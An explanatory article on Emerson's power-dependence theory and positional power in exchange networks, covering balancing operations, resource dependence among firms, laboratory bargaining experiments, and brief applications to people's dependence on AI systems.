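# Power-dependence theory and positional power in exchange networks

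## What is positional power?

Positional power is the power an actor gets from its position among others, rather than from what it owns or can do alone. The actor may be a person, a company, a state or any group that bargains as one. The best-known account is power-dependence theory, which the American sociologist Richard Emerson set out in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). It holds that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Sociologists have tested the idea for decades by having students bargain over points in a laboratory. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same bargaining problem using their own methods, and a few recent papers apply the theory to people who rely on AI systems.

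In a small town with only one plumber, people pay what the plumber asks and wait as long as they have to. If a second plumber opens a shop there, the first still has the same skills, tools and savings, but customers can now refuse the first plumber's terms because they have an alternative.

### Power as a possession, power as a relation

Emerson concluded that power belongs to the relation between two actors rather than to either actor alone. He thought research had suffered from treating power as a personal attribute, as people do in everyday speech. A researcher who does this asks who the power holders in a community are, ranks them, and calls the ranking a power structure. But the same person may dominate one neighbor and give way to another, and no ranking can represent relations in which X dominates Y, Y dominates Z, and Z dominates X. Saying that X has power therefore means very little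 unless we also say over whom. Emerson left personal traits, skills and wealth out of the general theory because what matters in one relation may not matter in the next.

Skill and money still matter, but only where somebody else needs them and cannot easily get them elsewhere. Emerson gave the example of a baseball team that values its pitcher above its center fielder. He thought the decisive reason was that good pitchers are harder to find, rather than that the pitcher does more for the team.

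The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* makes a related distinction between "power over" another actor and "power to" reach a goal. An actor can have one without the other. A hermit who can build a house and grow food has plenty of power to do things but no power over anyone. A caretaker with the only key to a shared workshop can do little with it except open the door, but everyone who works there has to stay on good terms with the caretaker. The distinction matters for AI because the best-known formal measures of an AI agent's power start from what the agent itself can bring about.

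Positional power is also narrower than the ability to get one's way by any means. The same entry separates power from force, such as dragging a man out of a room, which requires no choice from him, and from persuasion, which gets him to leave by changing his mind. Power in this sense leaves him a choice but attaches a penalty or a reward to it, so that he complies without being persuaded.

### Exchange relations and outside options

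The basic unit of the theory is the exchange relation, a tie through which two actors can each give the other something valued. Emerson meant this to cover everything from money and oil to emotional support. A home builder depends on a lender for capital, and a child depends on a playmate for the pleasure of playing together. Dependence is usually mutual (the lender wants borrowers too), but often unequal.

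An actor's outside option, the best it can get if the present deal fails, largely determines how much it depends on a partner. An employee who could find similar work nearby depends less on the current employer than one who would have to move to another city, so the difficulty of reaching an alternative matters as well as its existence. Economists reason the same way. *Networks* (2016), an overview of the economics of networks, gives the example of a buyer who has invested in a relationship with only one seller and may have little bargaining power because there is nobody else to trade with profitably.

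People can need a relation without liking it. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had already made this distinction in 1959. As *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010) recounts, they held that people judge a relationship against a general standard, which determines how satisfied they are, and against their alternatives, which affects whether they stay. A person can be miserable in a job and stay for years because every other job on offer is worse. Research on exchange and power adopted the comparison with alternatives and mostly left out the one that determines satisfaction.

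Emerson used a thought experiment about children to show how an outside option shifts power. Two children have only each other to play with, and they take turns. A third child then moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with just one of them. Neither of the original two has become stronger, cleverer or more fun, but only one of them now has another playmate. Emerson expected that child to gradually gain the upper hand and hear "yes" more often than "no", even if none of the three understood why.

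In that story the advantage exists from the day the new family arrives, and any bossing comes later. Research on exchange therefore distinguishes structural power from power use. Structural power is the advantage that a position makes possible, whether or not anyone uses it. Power use is the unequal division that results. This is an odd sense of "use", because if one side regularly comes away with more, the theory counts that as power use even when nobody threatened anyone or planned the result.

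According to *Interpersonal Power*, the social scientists Herbert Simon and Robert Dahl objected to drawing conclusions from potential power that someone might never use, and Dahl argued that power has an effect only when it is used. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had already given what looks like a good reply in 1937: people often comply in advance because they know what the other party could do. An employee who never asks for a raise because they expect a refusal has felt the employer's power, although the employer did nothing. Still, Simon and Dahl had a point about evidence, because a position alone doesn't show how much its occupant will take. Experiments have repeatedly found that people in advantaged positions take less than they could.

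### Dots, lines and two kinds of connection

An exchange network is a set of actors joined by exchange relations that affect one another. It helps to draw the network, with a dot for each actor and a line for each relation. But the drawing doesn't show how the relations affect one another, which is the most important part of the definition. Two relations that share an actor can affect each other in either of two opposite ways.

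Two exchange relations are negatively connected when dealing with one partner reduces dealing with the other. If someone has one free evening a week and two friends who would each like to have dinner, an evening spent with one friend is not available for the other. Relations are positively connected when dealing with one partner helps or is needed for dealing with another. For example, a café owner who buys beans from a roaster needs them to make coffee for customers, and buys more beans as coffee sales rise. The encyclopedia entry *Social Exchange Theory* makes the same contrast with suppliers. A firm that gets its parts from one vendor has no need to buy the same parts from another, but it may use what it gets from one supplier to obtain different goods elsewhere.

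The difference determines whether an actor in the middle can threaten to deal with one partner instead of the other. The person with the free evening can tell one friend that the other has offered to cook, but the café owner cannot press the roaster for a lower price by threatening to go to the customers instead.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns negative connection, as Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel note in *Social Exchange Networks* (2016), a review of forty years of laboratory work. The theories mostly concern it too. This limits how well the results generalize, because real supply chains usually mix negative and positive connections.

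### Four small networks and 24 points

In the standard bargaining game, each line in the network offers 24 points, which the two actors it connects may divide in any way they both accept. Each actor may close only one deal a round, which makes the network negatively connected. An actor who has no deal when the round ends gets nothing, an outcome called exclusion.

*The South Carolina Network Exchange Datasets* (Skvoretz, 2016) describes how one laboratory ran such games from 1989 to 1998. Students who did not know each other sat in separate rooms and bargained through computers, usually in rounds of three to five minutes, and the laboratory paid them according to the points they earned. The computers logged every offer. In one round from February 1994, on a line of four people lettered A to D, D opened after about three seconds by asking C for 16 of their 24 points. A asked B for 15. B replied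 by asking for 22, and four seconds later raised that to 23, which would have left A with one point. By the time A came down to 14, eleven seconds had passed. These were only opening bids, and a bargainer who asks for 23 may settle for much less.

Students in these experiments usually changed positions during a session. In the sessions that Emanuelson analyzed in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory* (2005), nearly all of which used networks with the same 24-point pool and one-deal limit, each student took a turn at every position. This guards against the confusion that Emerson complained about. If whoever holds a certain position tends to earn more, and everyone has held it, a forceful personality is a poor explanation.

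Four networks illustrate most of the interesting features of positional power. Three are lines of three, four and five actors. The fourth, called the stem, is a triangle of B, C and D, with A linked only to B. The table lists every way a round can end, assuming that two linked actors who are both still free always make a deal.

| Network | Ties | Deals that can close | Left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
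| Three-line | A–B, B–C | A–B | C |
| | | B–C | A |
| Four-line | A–B, B–C, C–D | A–B and C–D | nobody |
| | | B–C | A and D |
| Five-line | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | A–B and C–D | E |
| | | B–C and D–E | A |
| | | A–B and D–E | C |
| Stem | A–B, B–C, B–D, C–D | A–B and C–D | nobody |
| | | B–C | A and D |
| | | B–D | A and C |

Readers may want to guess now who does best in each network, and by how much. In the three-line, B seems to do best, because B always has a deal while A and C compete to deal with B. It is less obvious whether B ends up with 14 of the 24 points, 18, or nearly all of them.

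In the four-line, B and C each have two possible partners, and A and D each have one. B has two partners, as before, but is in a weaker position because B's only alternative to A is C, who is as well placed as B and has no reason to accept a bad offer.

In the five-line, B and D can never finish with nothing, but A, C and E can. This includes C even though many people will pick it as the most powerful position because it sits in the exact middle and has two partners. Borch and Girard show this in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks* by going through the three possible endings.

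In the stem, B has three partners, more than anyone in the other networks. Two of them, C and D, can also deal with each other and leave B to make terms with A. Counting partners alone would suggest that B is better off here than at the center of the three-line, where B has only two.

These networks are tiny, and researchers have studied few others. *Exchange Networks* (2003) counted 142,660 possible networks of up to nine actors under the one-deal rule and found that researchers had studied 51 of them. Two leading theories predict that about 4% of all these networks are strong-power networks, in which some positions can always be shut out by others that are never shut out themselves, compared with 43% of the networks in the literature. Experimenters favored dramatic cases, so a reader of this literature could easily overestimate how common extreme advantage is.

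### From playmates to AI

The theory's closest predecessor is Thibaut and Kelley's 1959 work, and Emerson credited them with a similar emphasis on dependence. Two years after Emerson's paper, the sociologist Peter Blau extended the analysis from small groups to large social structures in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), arguing that one-sided exchange creates differences of power. In 1972, Emerson extended his own analysis from pairs to networks. Experiments followed later in the decade, and a 1983 design by Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues became the model for many others.

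Economists were meanwhile studying the same problem within game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) notes that sociologists and economists often made similar discoveries independently, and credits the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos with introducing one of the central ideas to computer science. More recently, *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) proposes a new way to predict how linked buyers and sellers will divide their gains.

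Positional power matters for AI because a system can gain leverage when others come to need it, without gaining any new ability. For example, an accounting firm might adopt an AI system to prepare its clients' tax returns. Over the next two years the system doesn't change, but the staff who used to do the work leave, the firm does not replace them, and the clients' histories accumulate in a form that only this system can read. The firm then accepts a price increase that it would have rejected in the first month, even though the system would score the same on a test of its abilities as it did at the start.

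*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory to a personal version of this case. As people rely on an AI to remember their commitments and preferences, they find it increasingly hard to manage without its memory, while the AI can still work without theirs. The paper argues that the imbalance grows when users cannot take that stored history to another provider. Testing this prediction about people's alternatives requires studying the people themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, includes a scheme for classifying how much a user depends on the AI to function, using distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable as the sign. Such dependence gives someone leverage, but not necessarily the AI system, since a company usually sets the system's price and decides whether it stays available.

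## How does one party's dependence give another power?

Emerson derived power from dependence. People who need each other also want to influence each other, and each can grant or refuse something the other wants. He concluded that power over someone comes from controlling what that person values.

Actor A's dependence on actor B (Dab) rises with A's motivational investment (how much A wants what B can provide) and falls as the same thing becomes easier for A to get elsewhere. Emerson noticed that these two variables resemble demand and supply. He kept the word "dependence" because he also wanted to cover relations without prices, such as friendships, families and treaties between nations.

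The power of A over B (Pab) is the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome. It becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. In Emerson's account, this power can also extend beyond what B depends on A for. For example, a man who depends on a friend for love and respect may follow that friend into a crime he would otherwise have avoided.

Two equations connect the definitions:

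Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Improving itself gives A more power over B only if it changes what B wants from A or what B can get elsewhere.

### Equal power is still power

Emerson argued that power doesn't cancel out when two parties depend on each other equally. He compared Richard Loeb and Nathan Leopold, the accomplices in a notorious murder of 1924, with two casual friends. Both relations may be balanced, but each accomplice had power over the other that a casual friend doesn't have. Emerson thought one might even say that the relation itself controlled the pair.

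He therefore needed two quantities, power advantage (Pab minus Pba) and cohesion (the average of Dab and Dba). On an invented scale from 0 to 10, two casual friends might depend on each other at 2 and two accomplices at 9. The power advantage is zero in both pairs, but cohesion is 2 for the friends and 9 for the accomplices. If an employee depends on an employer at 9 and the employer depends on the employee at 5, then the employer has a power advantage of 4 and cohesion is 7.

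The same arithmetic explains the children's story. Suppose A and B, the original two, each have a dependence of 8 on the other. When C moves in and befriends A, A's dependence on B (Dab) falls to, say, 4. B still has only A, so Dba stays at 8. A now has a power advantage of 4 because B's power over A has halved, while A's power over B is unchanged.

C is no better off than B, since C also has only A to play with. One new friendship has produced two unequal relations, and A has the advantage in both. Emerson concluded that what happens in any one relation depends on the whole network around it. He also expected the children's self-images to change, with B feeling more dependent and A more powerful, which would help maintain the pattern.

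### Four ways back to balance

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable because the party with the advantage is tempted to use it, and the other party then looks for relief. If A has the advantage, the relation can return to balance only if B's dependence falls or A's rises. Each party's dependence has two variables, so there are exactly four ways to restore balance, which Emerson called balancing operations.

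| Operation | What changes | Result | Among the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | B wants A's goods less | Dba falls | B loses interest in playing together |
| New alternatives | B finds other sources | Dba falls | B makes another friend |
| Giving status | A wants B's goods more | Dab rises | B offers admiration that A enjoys |
| Coalition | A loses its other sources | Dab rises | B and C deal with A only as a pair |

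Looking for new alternatives changes the shape of the network. If B and C befriend each other, the line becomes a triangle in which everybody has two playmates, and every relation is balanced. If B and C find new friends D and E instead, the line gets longer, and D and E take the end positions that B and C had. Emerson predicted that networks would tend to close. He also expected people who all borrow from one lender to welcome a second, because it would give them an alternative. A government that relies on a foreign AI supplier likewise creates an alternative when it funds a domestic one.

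In the longer line, A and B have two playmates each, so they are equal by a simple count. When each actor may close only one deal, as in the five-line game, counting partners is no longer enough to determine power. Researchers worked out such cases only in later network experiments.

A coalition between B and C differs from a friendship between them. If they become friends, each can play with the other when A is unavailable, so A's power over them falls. If they form a coalition, they act toward A as a single party, so that A gets both or neither. This raises their power over A, though A's power over them may not change. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call for this kind of coalition. He added that B and C must be able to enjoy together whatever A provides. Two people who want the same job can't easily do that.

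A weaker party, B, can make a stronger party, A, more dependent by giving A status, though this may look like surrender. Prestige is easy to give, and many people value it highly. Once A has grown used to B's admiration, A would lose something by leaving.

### Complying at a lower cost

A weaker party can also keep the relation as it is and make compliance less painful, which Emerson called cost reduction. In his dated example, a young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and a man who takes her out now and then, while seeing others, presses her for sex. She might revise her moral views so that agreeing troubles her less, or give up on dating and turn to a career. Either would end her distress, but only giving up on dating reduces his power, because changing her views leaves her as dependent on him as before and unprotected against his next demand.

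For example, suppose a small publisher sells nearly all its books through one retailer, which starts to insist on special packaging. The publisher could buy a machine that does the packaging cheaply, or it could open its own shop. Either would stop the complaints, but only the shop would make it easier for the publisher to refuse when the retailer asks for a bigger discount.

Emerson applied the idea of cost reduction to children who absorb their parents' rules and to people in low castes who stop feeling their lack of freedom as a loss. He expected it in balanced relations too, where it would bring the parties closer. Cost reduction isn't always easy to distinguish from withdrawal. Emerson connected the resignation of low-caste people with both, since they may mind their treatment less and may also have stopped wanting what others withhold. An observer who sees only that someone has stopped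 resisting can't tell which has happened.

### Norms, authority and status

Emerson then tried to derive the structure of organized groups from coalitions. When three children play together, any two can gang up on the third, and the sides change by the minute. As the group settles down, the demands that members would jointly make of one another become predictable. Emerson identified those demands with norms. What the members expect of everyone is a group norm, and what they expect only of some is a role prescription. On this view, someone who knows a group's norms knows who would side against a person who broke them.

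Authority arises in the same way. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the dean, but they would back the professor if the dean demanded that the professor polish the dean's car. The coalition therefore limits the dean's power. It also gives the dean duties, since anyone a group commissions to enforce its rules is obliged to do so.

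To analyze status, Emerson treated the group as one party and each member as the other. He invented figures for a group of five, assuming that all five start out equally keen on the group and that members whom this group values highly are also welcome in other groups.

| Member | Group's dependence on member | Member's dependence on group at the start | After the group gives status | After the least valued withdraw |
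|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At the start, the group's dependence on A is 5 and A's dependence on the group is 1, so A has a power advantage of 4. This is precarious because the members the group needs most are also the most free to leave. The group then gives A and B special standing, which raises their dependence on the group until it matches the group's dependence on them. D and E are still at a disadvantage. If they stay long enough, they lose some of their interest in the group, and every power advantage reaches zero. This may never happen in groups that keep taking in newcomers at the bottom, where Emerson instead expected constant striving for status.

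Two members can both have balanced relations with the group, as the last column shows, and still differ in standing. A and the group depend on each other at a level of 5, while E and the group do so at a level of 1. Neither side has an advantage in either relation, but few members would mind if E left.

If people conform more when they depend more on a group, the table also implies that, once the group has given status, the members at the top and bottom should conform most and the one in the middle least (5, 4, 3, 4, 5). Emerson reported that experiments had found high conformity at both extremes in groups with changing membership. They had also found that highly valued members conformed strongly only when other groups valued them too, which fits the idea that the group uses status to keep members who could leave. But he gave these results in a few lines at the end of the paper, without figures,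 so they are weak support.

### Does the theory predict anything?

Emerson listed four routes to balance but did not specify which one people will take. He admitted this and said that a prediction must rest on the conditions of the particular case, which can rule some routes out, as when a company's rules stop its buyers from using a second supplier. Kim, Pinkley and Fragale (2005), in *Power Dynamics in Negotiation*, found that researchers had mostly left open which tactic works best when several are available. This is a serious gap because almost any reaction by a weaker party, from sulking to forming a union, fits one of the four routes or else counts as cost reduction, so the theory makes few predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

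Emerson also left open how motivational investment and availability combine, which he called an empirical question. He specified only that dependence rises with motivational investment and falls with availability. In 1980, Bacharach and Lawler proposed that B's dependence on A equals the value B places on dealing with A divided by the value of B's best alternative. Kim and colleagues used an example to show why this formula can't be right.

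Suppose A values a deal with B at 110 and has an alternative worth 100, while B values the deal at 220 and has an alternative worth 200. The ratio of the deal's value to the alternative's is 1.1 for both, so A and B should be equally powerful. Kim and colleagues took the deal to be worth 330 in total, so equal power should mean 165 each. But B would turn down 165 for the alternative worth 200, even though 330 is enough to leave both better off than their alternatives. The ratio is also undefined when the alternative is worth nothing, as it is for an actor with a single partner in the 24-point games.

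Kim and colleagues proposed a two-stage calculation. In the first stage, each party gets the value of its own alternative, which uses up 300 and leaves 30. The second stage divides the remaining 30 in proportion to how much each party offers the other beyond the other's alternative. A offers B an extra 20 (220 minus 200) and B offers A an extra 10, so A's potential power is 120 and B's is 210, nearly 64% of the total. Kim and colleagues based the second stage on evidence that negotiators tend to share a surplus in proportion to what each contributes. Game theorists often divide such a remainder equally, which would give A 115 and B 215.

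With this repair, A's own alternative counts directly toward A's power, whereas in Emerson's equations it only reduces B's power over A. Kim and colleagues thus calculated what a party could get from a deal, which isn't quite the same as how much resistance it could overcome.

One objection is that the theory is circular. If power is the other party's dependence, no observation could show that Pab differs from Dba. Some summaries are open to this objection. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, wrote that B depends on A to the degree that A has power over B, which on its own gives no way to find either quantity.

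Emerson's paper contains a reply to the charge of circularity. He insisted that any measure of power must refer to a change in B's conduct that results from A's demands, while dependence comes from what B wants and where else B can get it. A researcher can therefore give B a better alternative, keep everything else the same, and see whether B gives in less often. If B gave in just as often, that would be evidence against the theory. Negotiation researchers run roughly this test when they change the value of people's alternatives and compare the deals they reach. The reply works only if researchers measure dependence separately, because inferring it from B's obedience makes the reasoning circular again.

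Coercion is harder to explain in terms of dependence. In 1959, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of power: reward, coercion, expertise, legitimacy and a person's identification with someone else. Emerson wrote in a footnote that his notion of dependence was general enough to cover most of these bases, if not all, although his equations might seem to cover only reward. Kim and colleagues explained how this could work by counting punishments among the things that determine how much a deal is worth to someone.

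On that reading, a blackmail victim depends on the blackmailer for silence and has few other ways to get it, so the theory's equations apply. But the blackmailer created the need, and the victim would be better off if the two had never met, which isn't true of a builder who needs a loan. The theory can represent how much leverage the victim and the builder each face, but not this difference between them.

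### Firms that depend on other firms

In 1978, the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's account to whole organizations in *The External Control of Organizations*, an approach that became known as resource dependence theory. An organization needs money, materials, information and public acceptance, and other organizations control much of this. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) judged in *More than a Metaphor* that Pfeffer and Salancik added little to the theory of power itself. They did draw attention to how an organization can face conflicting demands from many such parties at once, so that satisfying one makes it harder to satisfy the next.

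Dependence between firms often runs both ways. General Motors once relied on Fisher Body for car bodies it could not buy in volume elsewhere, and Fisher relied on General Motors as its main customer. Pfeffer and Salancik cataloged how managers respond to such dependence, and Davis and Cobb ranked the tactics by how much they restrict the firm. From least to most restrictive, the tactics are finding a second supplier, joining a trade association, forming an alliance, inviting a supplier's executive onto the board, and merging.

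Several of these are business versions of Emerson's operations. A second supplier is a new alternative, a trade association can work as a coalition, and a board seat gives the stronger firm a stake in the weaker one's survival. A merger, by contrast, ends the relation instead of rebalancing it.

The early evidence came from comparing whole industries, and Davis and Cobb explained why that is risky. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, but American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The apparent competitors were probably firms in different businesses that the official statistics had grouped together, since a single code for chemicals covered DuPont, the drug maker Merck and the cosmetics company Revlon. Industries that trade a lot with each other had more mergers, as the theory predicts, but a pattern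 among industries need not hold among the firms in them.

For many years researchers cited the book far more often than they tested its claims. Wry and colleagues examined every study that cited it in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011 and found that the vast majority of the citations were ceremonial.

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, thought part of the trouble lay in the theory. Pfeffer and Salancik had used a single notion of interdependence that combined two quantities Emerson had kept separate, so Casciaro and Piskorski separated them again. Mutual dependence is how much two firms depend on each other in total, which matches Emerson's cohesion. Power imbalance is how unequal the two dependences are, which matches his power advantage. Two firms with dependences of 5 and 5 have the same mutual dependence as two with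 9 and 1, but only the second pair has a power imbalance.

They tested the distinction on mergers between firms in different American industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. The weaker firm in an unequal pair has good reason to want a merger, but the stronger firm profits from the existing relation and doesn't want to give that up. The firms that most need to escape their dependence may therefore find it hardest to merge. An analyst who measured only interdependence would have combined these two opposite effects and might have found no effect at all.

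In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens combined 147 studies of how organizations respond to dependence. Power imbalance and mutual dependence had the same average correlation with forming ties of any kind, 0.10, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation. This does not refute Casciaro and Piskorski, because the average covers alliances, shared directors and other arrangements as well as mergers, and a strong firm may accept an alliance with a partner that it would refuse to merge with. Drees and Heugens also found that alliances and shared directors went with greater autonomy, while mergers and joint ventures did not once they controlled for the other factors, which suggests that merging, the most drastic way of dealing with dependence, does little to increase autonomy.

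Having more power does not always help a party, either. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two large American carmakers dealt with their suppliers. A carmaker did worse where its suppliers depended on it more than it depended on them, although the researchers had expected it to do better. A supplier's advantage made no difference to the carmaker's results. High joint dependence improved them, partly because the two firms then worked together more and exchanged better information.

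Piskorski and Casciaro offered a possible explanation in *Social Forces*. They argued that when two parties need each other a great deal and one has more power, quarrels over fairness make them deal less often. The stronger party then gets a larger share of a much smaller total, and can end up with less than it would have had as an equal. For example, 60% of 50 is 30, while half of 100 is 50. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 fit this prediction, but these figures also describe whole industries and may be misleading when applied to single firms.

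## What did the laboratory experiments find?

Experimenters decide who may deal with whom and assign people to positions, so they can separate the effect of position from other differences between people better than studies of whole industries can for firms. Decades of such experiments support Emerson's central claim. People whose position guarantees them a partner earn more than people who sometimes finish a round without one, mainly because people who were left out of a deal ask for less the next time.

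### How to run a session

A session on the four-line needs four students in separate rooms and takes an hour or two. In the sessions Emanuelson analyzed, the students first worked through a tutorial and practiced on a different network. Each student then played 16 rounds, four at each position, while the screen showed everyone the whole network and what the deals were worth.

During a round, a student can offer any linked partner a split of the points, such as 14 for the sender and 10 for the partner. The partner accepts, refuses or makes a counteroffer. At the South Carolina laboratory, the student who made an offer originally had to confirm it after the partner accepted, but after August 1996 acceptance alone closed the deal. The round ends when time runs out or when no two linked students are both still free to make a deal.

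Some experiments show participants everything, while others hide the partners' profits, the shape of the network, or even a participant's own place in it. A participant who sees a partner taking 20 of the 24 points may refuse the deal as unfair. Hiding profits removes that reason to refuse, so the design shows the effect of position alone more clearly, but its results are less informative about situations where people know what the other side is making.

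### Five people in a line

*The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), by Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi, reported the experiment that later researchers copied most. Cook's group randomly assigned participants to positions in a five-person network and, unlike the South Carolina laboratory, kept them there throughout. Neuhofer and colleagues explain that the group restricted what participants could see so that their ideas about fairness would have less effect.

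The network was a line of five positions, A–B–C–D–E. C is in the middle, so it ranked first on the usual measures of centrality. Power-dependence theory predicted that B and D would gain the most, because each has a neighbor at the end of the line who can deal with nobody else. B and D did gain the most, and C did not share their advantage even though it has as many partners as they do. Cook and colleagues also simulated bargaining on somewhat larger networks.

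Cook and Emerson had already shown in 1978 that an actor can have an advantage without having more partners. They gave everyone the same number of partners and varied what the deals were worth. Differences in earnings shrank to very little when all deals were equally valuable, but when deals with one actor were worth more than other deals, that actor kept an advantage because the others could earn only a few points by dealing with each other.

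### How missing a deal lowers the price

In the five-line, A, C and E compete for B and D, so at least one of the three misses out in every round. In *Exchange Networks*, a computer simulation that Phillip Bonacich published in 2011, actors who missed out offer their partners more in the following round, and actors who got a deal offer less.

Suppose A, C and E each start by asking for 12 of the 24 points, and B and D each accept the lowest request available to them. If two requests are equally low, either may be accepted. After each round, A, C and E each ask for 1 point more if they got a deal and 4 points less if they didn't.

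| Round | A asks for | C asks for | E asks for | Deals | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | A–B, C–D | E |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 8 | B–C, D–E | A |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 9 | A–B, D–E | C |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | A–B, C–D | E |

By round 4, each of the three has missed out on a deal once and asks for 10 instead of 12. Three rounds later, they ask for 8. Having a second partner doesn't help C. After two deals in a row C asks for 14, while B and D each have another neighbor who asks for only 9. Nobody has to make a threat or understand the network for this to happen, because B only has to take the lower of two offers.

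The step sizes matter a good deal. If people who missed out asked for only 2 points less, their two raises would cancel the cut, and all three would be back at 12 in round 4. (The table leaves out that B and D would probably grow more demanding too, since they always get a deal.) So the theories need measurements of how strongly real people react to each outcome.

In *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky (1997) found that participants lowered their demands significantly more after being excluded than they raised them after making a deal. Power therefore grows more because people fear being excluded again than because they become greedy.

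Thye and colleagues also found that participants with several possible partners asked for more from the partner they had just dealt with, but not from those they had left out. In the three-line, B would then ask A for more after a deal with A, while offering C the same terms as before. Deals should therefore move back and forth between A and C, so that both regularly end a round with nothing.

Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors’ Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, examined five networks and found that people generally raised their demands after deals and lowered them after exclusion, again by different amounts. These amounts depended on the participants' experience, the type of network and the position, so no single pair of numbers, like the 1 and 4 above, will describe everyone.

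### Why some advantages stay small

The three-line and the five-line are strong-power networks, where at least one weaker actor is left without a deal however low the bids go. In the three-line, A can undercut C, but then C has nothing and has to undercut A, so the pressure to bid lower continues.

In the four-line, the pressure on A and D to accept less weakens as they make concessions. They are left out only when B and C deal with each other, and B and C would split the points evenly because they are equally well placed. Once A is willing to accept 10 or 11 points, B gets more from A than from C, so B and C stop dealing with each other and A is no longer left out. A then has little reason to accept less.

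The observed divisions fit this account. Emanuelson compared periods within each session, using the last three rounds of each period in the four-line and the stem. In the four-line, B averaged 13.65 points in the better of the first two periods and 13.50 in the worse of the last two, only about a point and a half above an even split. In the stem, where B has three partners, the corresponding averages were 14.98 and 14.04.

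Her eight networks were all weak-power networks. The averages she compared for their advantaged positions ranged from 12.07 to 16.20 points, so even the highest was about two-thirds of the pool. She compared the best early period with the worst late one, which should make a decline easy to find, but none of the eight drops was statistically significant. The advantage seems to have been present early and changed little.

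### Thirty-six people at once

Most of these experiments used networks of six people or fewer. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) had 36 people bargain simultaneously. Each link was worth $2 and each game lasted 60 seconds. Participants saw their neighbors' offers, how many partners each neighbor had, how many deals each neighbor could close, and each neighbor's best current offer from others. The researchers ran 18 combinations of network and deal limits three times each and reassigned people at random every time. The 54 games produced 1,271 deals.

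Some of the networks used the one-deal rule and had a mixture of well-connected and poorly connected positions. In these networks, people with more partners got a larger share of each deal (a correlation of 0.59), and people whose neighbors had more partners got a smaller share (a correlation of −0.60). Both results follow from dependence, since a person with many partners has less need of any one of them.

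Chakraborty and colleagues also built a network to test whether people's deals depend on others further away in the network. It contained two groups of three positions that looked identical on the screen. Each position had six partners, and each of those partners had seven partners. Only the first group's partners were linked to people who had no other partner, so the first group was competing with desperate rivals it couldn't see. The first group averaged 35% of a deal and the second 57%. This comparison rests on three one-minute games, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result is consistent with Emerson's view that what happens in one relation depends on the network around it.

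Strong power was also less extreme in the large games than predicted. If everyone bargained only for money, someone with two neighbors who have no other partner should get nearly everything, because the neighbors would keep undercutting each other. On this reasoning, at least 30 deals in the one-deal networks of mixed connectedness should have given one person a 98% share. Only 10 deals there gave anybody more than 90%. One minute may have been too short for bids to fall all the way, though shares in earlier experiments on small networks had also stopped short of the extreme. Fairness and loyalty to familiar partners are other possible explanations.

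People also missed deals that the network allowed. In 36 of the 54 games, at least one linked pair ended without a deal although both could still have made one. Participants left 7.9% of the available money unclaimed, and such pairs accounted for more than half of that money. A list of every way a round can end, like the one for the four small networks, therefore understates how often people end up with nothing.

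### More than one deal a round

Suppose B in the three-line may close two deals a round instead of one. The connections in the network stay the same, but B can now deal with both A and C, so A and C no longer have to undercut each other. In 1993, Skvoretz and Willer found in small networks that an actor in B's position took a smaller share when the experimenters raised its deal limit.

Chakraborty and colleagues found the same at a larger scale. In an earlier session that used many of the same networks, people could deal with all their partners, and 82% of deals were even splits. When the researchers limited the number of deals, only a third were even splits, and the average split moved to about 60:40.

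Being allowed more deals made participants weaker in one of the 36-person networks. Everyone had four partners, but half the participants could close one deal and the other half could close three. In deals between the two groups, the one-deal participants took 57% of the amount being split. Someone who needs only one deal can turn down three of the four partners, while someone hoping for three deals can lose only one. In a version where one-deal participants had only three-deal neighbors, their share rose to 68%.

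This result narrows the cases to which the three-line applies. The three-line resembles a landlord with one apartment and two applicants. A streaming service, by contrast, can accept every subscriber, so subscribers don't have to outbid each other for a place. Any power the service has over them must come from something else, such as how little it would lose if any one of them left.

### Deals that depend on each other

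Researchers have used the term "positively connected" for two different situations. Neuhofer and colleagues apply it to networks where people may close several deals and one deal has no effect on the next. In Emerson's sense, one deal helps the other or is necessary for it. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (2013), an overview of an approach associated with the sociologist David Willer, calls the first situation null connection and has a separate category, inclusion, for deals that require each other. It lists exclusion as one of seven structural conditions that affect power.

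*Inclusion and ordering*, which reports an experiment on such conditions, defines inclusion as a situation in which an actor must complete deals with two or more others before benefiting from any of them. For example, a developer who needs two neighboring plots of land loses the value of the first purchase if the second owner refuses to sell.

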